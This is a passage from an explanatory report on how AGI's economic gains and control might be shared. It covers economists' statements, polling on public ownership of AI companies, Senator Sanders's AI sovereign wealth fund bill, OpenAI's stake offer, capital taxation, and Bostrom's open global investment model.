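On 13 July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers published a short statement titled *We Must Act Now*. Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it, and the signatories include 16 Nobel laureates (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed, according to Fortune (2026).

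The signatories warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. AP reported that they named large-scale job losses as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They asked economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the change and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI towards complementing people, according to MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

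The statement proposes no tax, dividend or rule about who may own or direct AI systems. Its request to "steer" AI is closest to the use version of the claim, but it leaves open who should steer. Agrawal went further in his own comment, saying that whether AI raises living standards or "severely concentrates wealth" depends on how people redesign their political and economic systems.

Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed the text, said in *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) that it was too weak because it gave governments no principle to follow. He wanted companies to design AI to help workers rather than replace them. The text's vagueness probably made it easier to collect signatures from people who disagree with each other. For example, Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted the larger forecasts, signed alongside Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark.

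Acemoglu also told Guggenheim that the acceleration in AI around the end of 2025 had surprised him, and that AI could do 10 per cent of jobs within ten years. If a sceptic has changed his view this much, the 14 per cent chance that economists gave to rapid progress may already be too low. Karger and colleagues similarly found that members of a separate expert panel gave rapid progress a higher chance in February 2026 than they had before, but that their economic forecasts had hardly changed.

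### Retraining or guaranteed jobs

Karger and colleagues also asked whether the United States should adopt six policies: retraining, better unemployment insurance, a UBI, a large federal AI programme, a tax on heavy AI electricity use, and a guaranteed job for any adult who wants one. Nearly 72 per cent of economists supported retraining, as did over three quarters of the public. But only 14 per cent of economists wanted the job guarantee, compared with 57 per cent of the public. Among economists, 37 per cent supported the UBI, as did 48 per cent of the public.

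The question about support didn't ask people to assume any AI scenario, so the answers are about something like today's economy. One of the economists' main objections to the UBI was that it would discourage work, and they expected it to lower participation by two percentage points by 2030. That objection would matter little if there were hardly any paid work left. They also disliked how the UBI would be funded. The UBI would pay every adult $1,000 a month from a 15 per cent tax on all goods and services, which shoppers would pay whether or not they owned any AI shares.

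None of the six policies would change who owns AI companies or who runs them.

### The poll on giving the public half the shares

The polling company Verasight did ask about ownership in its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026). It surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June, while the ban on Fable 5 was in force. Half the sample read that a senator had proposed a law requiring AI companies to hand over half of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". Of these 849 people, 69 per cent supported the proposal.

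The other 841 people read the same sentence with the name of its sponsor, Senator Bernie Sanders, and 64 per cent supported it. Each half has a margin of error of about four points, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The name seems to have mattered more among Republicans, whose support was 59 per cent without it and 48 per cent with it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

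Firm support is probably lower than 69 per cent. Only 21 per cent supported the proposal strongly, while 48 per cent supported it "somewhat". The question had no "don't know" option. When Verasight offered the same sample "not sure" in a question about who should settle AI safety disputes, 35 per cent chose it. The questionnaire also lists the proposal after questions about AI-made weapons, job losses and cyberattacks, which may have made respondents warier of AI companies.

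Verasight didn't test any arguments against the proposal. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) mentions several, including shareholders' property rights and the risk that investors would stop funding AI. A respondent whose pension fund owned AI shares might also have wanted to know whether the fund would be compensated.

In a larger poll, reported in CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), the firm Blue Rose Research tested 79 economic policies by showing people a short case for and against each one. After people read both, 61 of the policies had more supporters than opponents. Policies on jobs and training did significantly better than those on ownership, tax or income support. CSAIP develops policies of this kind, so it has an interest in finding them popular, but that makes its weaker result for ownership more believable.

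People also seem to choose differently when they see several options together. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports another June poll, in which respondents could tick every AI policy they would ask for. The most popular was a tax that paid a dividend, which 39.9 per cent ticked. Ticking a box takes more initiative than agreeing with a proposal, so this figure is probably closer to the share of people who would ask for such a policy.

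The question about the stock fund also left out who would vote the fund's shares. Someone who wanted a yearly cheque and someone who wanted the public to decide what AGI was used for could both have answered yes. These are very different aims, since a fund could own half of Anthropic's stock and still lose every general vote on which the founders agreed.

### Who people want in charge

In a Verasight survey, 49 per cent of respondents wanted the government to have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies, and 15 per cent preferred the companies. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answers, even though a Republican administration was then blocking Anthropic's models. On a separate question with no "not sure" option, 81 per cent favoured letting the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk.

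People don't necessarily trust the officials who would use that power. Asked whether the government or Anthropic was better placed to judge the safety of the disputed model, 30 per cent chose the government, 14 per cent Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they didn't know enough to answer. An AP-NORC poll in October, covered in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), found little confidence in either party's ability to manage AI.

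Eight in ten people in the AP-NORC poll wanted AI kept under human control. Almost every arrangement in this debate would meet that condition, including a dictator's monopoly on AGI. To find out who people think should control how AGI is used, a pollster would have to offer specific options, such as a company's founders, the President, Congress and a public board.

### Whether machine income seems earned

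Support for sharing AI's profits might grow if people came to see them as unearned. *Inequality of Opportunity and Income Redistribution* (2022) summarises experiments in which people decide how to divide money between others. Most accept inequality that comes from effort but even it out when it comes from luck. If robots did all the work, their owners could no longer attribute their income to their own labour, so it would look more like luck.

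However, most of these experiments used obvious luck, such as a coin flip, and the luck in an AI fortune is harder to see. Someone who bought chip shares in 2015 may have been lucky, clever or already rich, and may believe the gain came entirely from good judgement. Another reason for doubt is that American support for redistribution has stayed flat while circumstances beyond people's control have come to matter more for incomes.

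The experiments divide income from people's work, so they are only indirect evidence about income from machines. In a closer test, one of two players would have a program that does the task for her. She would get it by chance in some rounds, buy it with money she had earned in others, and build it herself in the rest. Observers could then divide the two players' earnings. If observers shared out the income from a bought program as readily as a coin-flip prize, savers could expect little sympathy for the argument that they had prepared for AGI.

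### Popular policies and public influence

In May, 78 per cent of Americans polled said they had little or no say in how companies and the government develop and regulate AI, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). In a survey of 1,330 adults a few months earlier, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

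The experts also doubted that the policies they liked would be adopted. Economists put the chance that the United States would adopt a retraining programme by the end of 2026 at 10 per cent, and the chance of a UBI or a job guarantee at under 1 per cent. These estimates are low largely because the deadline was short. Some respondents thought that Congress would act once AI had put more people out of work, and that rapid AI progress would make a UBI inevitable.

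That prediction depends on voters still having influence when the job losses come. Alaskan legislators approve larger dividends in election years, so politicians do respond to public demand when they need votes. But everyone who answered these polls lives in a country whose government still needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If a government no longer needed them after AGI, the same 69 per cent majority could have much less effect on it.

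Pollsters could help researchers to detect such a change by repeating the same questions every year, including the one about the stock fund.

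## Policy proposals: sharing the income and sharing the votes

A share usually carries both a claim on profit and a vote, but a government can give people the claim without the vote. Trammell and Ho therefore rank the main plans for sharing AGI's output by how much control citizens would get over the capital that produces it. The ranking does not depend on how much money the state raises, so two plans that cost the same can be far apart.

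### From gifts to off switches

Philanthropy gives citizens no control, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it. With a UBI, citizens can still vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate the companies that do business in their country.

A sovereign wealth fund adds a little more control, since the state can influence companies as a shareholder. The state also keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital gives each citizen income-earning assets, such as shares, so people can vote and collect dividends without going through an official. In the most far-reaching version, citizens would also have a switch to shut down some of the equipment they own, as a replacement for striking.

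In the income formula from the first section, a UBI or a state fund raises *T*, the transfers a household receives, while universal basic capital raises *s*, the household's ownership share in the companies.

The ordering is only approximate. Trammell and Ho point out that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than millions of tiny holdings. Shares in people's own names might also carry no votes, which would leave their owners with little more say than people on a UBI.

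### The choice between cash and capital

The argument for giving people cash is that they know their own needs. Someone with a UBI could buy bonds, non-voting shares, voting shares at a slightly higher price, or a family farm. They could also spend it all and trust that the next payment will come. A person who needs an operation this year may reasonably prefer the money to a vote at a shareholders' meeting. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might still hand out capital instead of cash.

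People may save too little or invest badly, especially if they grew up expecting to live on wages. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who were building large stakes. A government can forbid such sales, but this makes the asset worth less to anyone who urgently needs cash.

Concentrated ownership can also harm people who took no part in the sale. If a woman sells her voting shares to a billionaire, she gets the full price, but her neighbours bear part of the risk from his added power. Trammell and Ho compare this concern to the American founders' argument that widespread gun ownership protects everyone from oppression. This reason is the most relevant to the use version of the claim, but it only applies to votes that can change a decision, and Anthropic's Class A votes usually can't.

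Finally, a state fund can buy into private companies that turn small investors away. It can also cast one large block of votes, whereas a million small shareholders would each have to study the question and vote.

### What Senator Sanders's bill would do

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would therefore cover chip makers such as Nvidia as well as OpenAI and Anthropic.

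Each company would issue new shares to a fund in the US Treasury until the fund held half of every class of its shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion, and an investor who had owned 10 per cent would then own 5. Sanders's office describes this as a one-time tax, but under the bill the company would also owe the fund a free share for every share it issued later, including those it gave to staff. If it sold $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, it would owe the fund another $10 billion's worth.

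The household in the first section owned five billionths of the AGI companies. The bill would cut this to 2.5 billionths, but an equal split of the fund's half among 130 million households would be worth another 3.8 billionths to each, bringing this household's total to 6.3 billionths. Any household that owned less than an equal share of the companies would also gain. However, each would lose part of a stake it could sell and receive a claim that depended on Congress.

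A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and elect as many directors as those votes allowed. If Meta split off its AI business with its present share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from 60 per cent to 30, other shareholders would have 20 per cent and the commission 50. The commission could then block any resolution that needs a majority, but it would need an ally to pass one if all the other shareholders voted against it. In practice, many small shareholders don't vote.

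Anthropic would be more complicated, because one of its shares carries 50.1 per cent of general votes and another elects four of its seven directors. If the fund received a second share of each kind with equal rights, the commission would have half the general votes and could deadlock with the Long-Term Benefit Trust over the four board seats.

The directors the commission chose would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency. They could put these goals ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to the company.

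Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else. An AI company couldn't have an owner that was in any other business. Read literally, this rule would force Amazon and Google to give up their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft to give up its shares in OpenAI.

The president would appoint the commissioners for five years with the Senate's consent, choosing four from the Senate majority leader's lists and three from the House Speaker's. No more than four could belong to one party. Commissioners couldn't own shares in the companies, have worked for one in the two years before their appointment, or take a job at one for five years after leaving the commission. They would have to publish their votes every quarter.

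The Senate bill authorises Congress to spend 5 per cent of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments and on services such as health care, education and housing. Congress would still have to pass a law to release the money, much as Alaska's legislature has to approve that state's dividend, and nobody would have a right to a particular sum.

The bill's prospects are poor. In June, Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in November, but the present Congress ends in early January, and unpassed bills will lapse. Sanders would have to reintroduce his, and President Trump could veto it.

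The courts might also strike it down. According to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned in August that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional. The US government has to pay compensation when it takes private property but not when it collects a tax, so the outcome could depend largely on whether judges accepted the transfer as a tax.

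### OpenAI's offer and Trump's statements

In a policy plan published earlier in 2026, OpenAI proposed something much smaller: a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered to donate between 1 and 5 per cent of its shares to start such a fund, and had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) adds, citing the Financial Times, that Sam Altman wanted other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent too.

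Trump has supported the general idea without committing to a version of it. In early June he told reporters that companies might give the public "pieces", so that it "essentially becomes a partner". He was still looking to secure government stakes later that month, according to *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026). His administration has bought stakes in companies before, including the chip maker Intel.

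| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's reported offer | Trump's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | 50% of each covered company | 1 to 5% of OpenAI, and perhaps 5% of other leading developers | No figure |
| Who would hold the shares | A fund in the US Treasury | A public wealth fund | The government, on behalf of the public |
| Whether the shares vote | Yes, and they elect directors | No published terms | No published terms |
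| Who appoints the managers | The president, from congressional leaders' lists, with the Senate's consent | No published terms | No published terms |
| How money reaches people | Payments and services, if Congress approves them | The fund shares its returns with citizens | No published terms |
| Latest position | Lapses in January 2027 unless it passes first | Early talks in July 2026 | Talks with companies, with no details public as of July 2026 |

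Neither OpenAI's offer nor Trump's remarks had become a detailed public plan by the autumn. In October, the critical essay *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described the wealth fund as an idea that was "circulating".

The unspecified terms of the donation matter more than the size of the stake. If OpenAI donated non-voting shares, the public would get some money but no influence. Even with votes, a 5 per cent stake would rarely decide anything, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the directors. A government could get more influence from a small stake by asking for a board seat or a veto over certain decisions, as minority investors in private companies often do.

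### What each stake would pay

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office values half of the covered companies at $7 trillion, which makes the whole worth $14 trillion. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, puts 5 per cent of OpenAI at $42 billion. Dividing the yearly payout equally among about 340 million Americans gives:

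| Stake | Value | Paid per person at 0.5% a year | At 3% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42 billion | $0.62 | $3.70 | $6.20 |
| 5% of all covered companies | $700 billion | $10 | $62 | $103 |
| 50% of all covered companies | $7 trillion | $103 | $618 | $1,029 |
| 50%, after the companies grow tenfold | $70 trillion | $1,029 | $6,180 | $10,290 |

OpenAI's stake alone would pay each American about the price of a sandwich each year. The 50 per cent stake would pay each person just over $1,000 a year, as Sanders estimates, but only at the highest payout rate, which is doubtful. Roll Call reports that the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Since other investors would own the other half and receive the same dividend per share, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year to give the fund $350 billion. Anthropic expects to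 pay no dividends for the foreseeable future, and Sanders himself acknowledged that many AI companies aren't yet profitable. Large technology companies currently pay dividends nearer to 0.5 per cent of their value, which would give each person about $100 a year.

The commission could use its votes to demand higher dividends. This would give the public some influence over *d*, the fraction of profit that companies pay out. But companies can't spend money they pay out as dividends on new data centres, so larger payments now might mean a smaller fund later.

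Even if it paid out 5 per cent of its value a year, the fund would need about $82 trillion of shares to give everyone $1,000 a month, nearly twelve times Sanders's estimate. AGI could make the companies that valuable, but until it does, public ownership would supplement wages rather than replace them.

### Taxing capital that can leave

A government could leave ownership of the shares unchanged and tax the income. In the June essay that Roll Call quotes, Dario Amodei suggested funding a universal basic income from taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax. He also mentioned universal capital accounts, which would be a form of universal basic capital.

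AI companies are difficult to tax because capital moves more easily than people do. Suppose AI companies in one country earn $100 billion a year. A 40 per cent tax raises $40 billion if they all stay. But if a neighbouring country charges 10 per cent, owners keep $90 of every $100 there and $60 at home. Once three quarters of the business has left, the 40 per cent tax raises $10 billion, the same as a 10 per cent tax would have raised if nobody had moved.

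Progressive taxes, which charge the rich a higher rate, are especially vulnerable because the people meant to pay the top rate have the most reason to avoid it. Someone who earns $1 billion a year from capital would save $300 million by moving it, which would easily cover the legal fees. Someone who earns $10,000 would save only $3,000 and would probably leave it where it is.

AGI could make it easier for companies to avoid high taxes by locating elsewhere. Companies now accept high taxes partly because the skilled workers they need live in places like California. If machines did the work, owners could build wherever there was land, electricity and a friendly government. A finished data centre is hard to move, but its owner can build the next one somewhere else.

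Owning shares avoids part of the problem, because the fund would receive its dividends wherever the company moved. Sanders's bill also has rules against leaving. If a foreign company took over an American AI company, US tax law would treat the buyer as American if the American company's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer, or if its managers and a significant part of its business stayed in the United States. Staff who resigned and started a new laboratory abroad would not trigger this rule.

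Governments could also tax things that can't move. Land is the best example, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of income, which suggests that such a tax would raise too little for a long time. Governments could instead charge companies according to their sales in the country, as one proposal for universal basic capital does. A company can avoid a tax on profits by moving its headquarters, but it would owe this charge for as long as it sold to customers in the country.

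### Which policies still work after full automation

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares these policies using a single model. In the model, production needs both physical capital, including chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI software can supply. The two are complements, so more thinking is of little use without more physical capital.

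As long as AI is a tool, or can do only some of the essential tasks, human thinking remains scarce and workers keep a substantial share of income. After full automation, software can do all the thinking and run on any available chip. Physical capital then becomes the scarce input, and its share of income approaches 100 per cent. AI software may earn a great deal during the transition, but its share eventually falls towards zero.

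This affects how well a "token tax", a tax on the use of AI models, works over time. At first it can reduce inequality more than a general tax on capital, because so few people own AI companies. But it raises less if AI software's share of national income falls. For example, a 10 per cent tax on AI software's income raises 2 per cent of national income when software's share is 20 per cent, but only 0.1 per cent if that share later falls to 1 per cent.

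| Policy | AI as a tool, or partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Spreads both ownership and income | Spreads both, when ownership of capital decides nearly everyone's income |
| Tax on capital, chips or robots, paid out as a UBI | Spreads income but not ownership | Spreads income but not ownership |
| Auctioned permits to build chips and robots, paid out as a UBI | Spreads income but not ownership | Spreads income but not ownership |
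| Tax on land or energy, paid out as a UBI | Spreads income, but less reliably | Spreads income, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as a UBI | Spreads income, but less strongly | Spreads income, but less strongly |
| Token tax, paid out as a UBI | Helps at first, with no lasting effect | No lasting effect |

Taxes on consumption look best during the transition, because they discourage investment less. They could fail after full automation if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption, such as building more chips. The state would then have to tax capital directly.

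In theory, a capital tax that funds a UBI can produce the same incomes as universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues expect the tax to do worse in practice because owners would keep the capital and have strong incentives to hide it, move it or lobby for a UBI that grew more slowly than their profits. Universal basic capital grows with the economy automatically. It keeps working only if people can't sell their holdings or accumulate more, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

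Growiec and colleagues claim that a UBI alone leaves inequality unchanged. This is true of the measure they use, the variance of incomes, because adding the same sum to everyone's income doesn't change the dollar gaps between them. But it does change the ratios. If two people earn $10,000 and $90,000 and each receives another $20,000, the richer one goes from having nine times as much to having less than four times as much, which most people would call a large reduction in inequality. Growiec and colleagues are right that the result depends mainly on who pays for the UBI.

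The model also gives reason to prefer some of the US plans to others. Sanders's bill covers chips, data centres and robots, which Growiec and colleagues expect to earn nearly all the income eventually. A fund that held shares only in companies that make AI models could miss most of that income, unless those companies also came to own most of the machines.

### Shares for people outside the United States

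All three US plans would pay Americans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, instead proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and that anyone in any country be able to buy their shares. The host government would regulate the companies for safety but would promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks the present system is already fairly close to this, so he sees the main task as resisting proposals that would move away from it.

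He argues that property law is older and better tested than any institution governments could invent for AGI in a hurry. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a reason to defend the companies' property rights. A rival power that could share in the profits might be less tempted to race.

Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare worldwide share ownership with a nationalised American project. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they shared ownership of AGI equally and everyone else got nothing, the world's Gini coefficient for AGI ownership would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal. He adds that a secret project might not be under democratic control. Harry Truman, for example, didn't know about the Manhattan Project until he became president.

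The comparison is fair, but the poorest people would own practically nothing in either case. Bostrom suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. At a 5 per cent payout, a country of 20 million people would need $400 billion of shares to pay each person $1,000 a year, which is far more than any poor country could afford.

Foreign investors might also get a much smaller share of the control than of the profit. In Bostrom's example, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, while shares with 10 votes and founders' shares with 1,000 votes would be reserved for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI. If a company issued 900 million one-vote shares, 90 million 10-vote shares and 10 million founders' shares, the founders' shares would make up 1 per cent of the company and carry 85 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only illustrative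 and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

Owning shares wouldn't guarantee access either. Under Bostrom's model, the US government could still have banned foreigners from using Fable 5 in June, including any who owned part of Anthropic. To address this, Bostrom suggests giving other countries something to bargain with. The company could put data centres in those countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort. Or it could build hardware that would shut down if enough key-holders agreed, like the off switch discussed earlier but controlled by governments instead of citizens.

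His model and Sanders's bill are hard to combine. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. If it held 1.5 per cent of a covered company, Sanders's bill would halve that stake without compensation, and the benefits would go to Americans. A foreign government that had bought shares to prepare for AGI would learn that the United States could reduce its stake again.

### Whether a state would regulate companies it owns

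A government that profits from AI companies may be reluctant to restrict them. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the state as a shareholder to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises the government's conflict of interest.

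The worry about the government's financial incentives seems exaggerated for a small stake. The federal government already takes 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit through the corporate tax. A 5 per cent stake would raise its share to about 25 cents, and a 50 per cent stake to about 60. OpenAI's offer would therefore hardly change those incentives, though it might still win goodwill from the officials who accepted it.

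A 50 per cent stake would create a real conflict of interest. If a new safety rule cut the companies' value by 10 per cent, the fund would lose $700 billion and each person's yearly payment would fall by about $100 at the 5 per cent rate. Politicians would face complaints about that in every election. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, argues that the government would also have an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill forbids using the fund for bailouts, but Congress could still pay for one with other money or help the companies with cheap electricity and government contracts.

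Sanders expects ownership to have the opposite effect. He wants the commission to block developments that would hurt people, and its directors would be free to put safety before profit. This could work better than regulation in one respect, because a director can learn about a dangerous model before its release. But the directors would be responsible for protecting both the public's safety and its income, and would have to choose when the two conflicted.

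Separating the fund's financial role from safety regulation would help. Norway's fund can leave safety to others because it owns small stakes in thousands of companies, most of which Norway doesn't regulate. A US fund that owned half of every large American AI company couldn't leave safety to others in the same way. The conflict between the two roles would be smaller if the fund held non-voting shares and an independent agency set the safety rules, but the fund would then lack the control that Sanders wants.

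### Politicians or citizens

Public ownership could also move control from founders to politicians while giving citizens little more control than they had before. Under Sanders's bill, citizens could not vote the shares, sell them or choose a commissioner. Their influence would come through voting for the president and members of Congress, who decide many other things as well. If one party held the presidency and both houses of Congress, its leaders would write all seven lists and its president would choose from them.

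The bill has some protections against this. Besides the limit of four commissioners from one party, it allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". But the law on the Federal Trade Commission uses the same words, and Trump still dismissed two of that commission's members in 2025.

The larger danger is that the commission's seven members would have half the votes in every large AI developer, chip maker and robot company in the country. If they could give orders to all these companies, a customer refused by one would have no other company to buy from. The commission would be smaller than the fictional Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, which decides who gets the AI's help in an election.

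Sanders's bill tries to prevent this by forbidding the commission to use its votes in ways that coordinate competing companies. The rule would be useful, but it could conflict with Sanders's own aim of letting the public slow AI down. One company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. If the commission voted to delay new models at every company, a court might well find that it had coordinated their conduct.

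A UBI would avoid this concentration but leave the founders in charge. Universal basic capital would spread the votes, but few people would study the questions before using a vote that counted for so little. In 1994 the economist John Roemer published a scheme that offers a compromise and that, as Growiec and colleagues note, resembles universal basic capital. Citizens would hold coupons and invest them through competing mutual funds. They couldn't sell the coupons for cash, so the rich couldn't buy them up. A citizen who disliked how one fund voted could move her coupons to another without waiting for an election, a choice that Sanders's bill doesn't offer.
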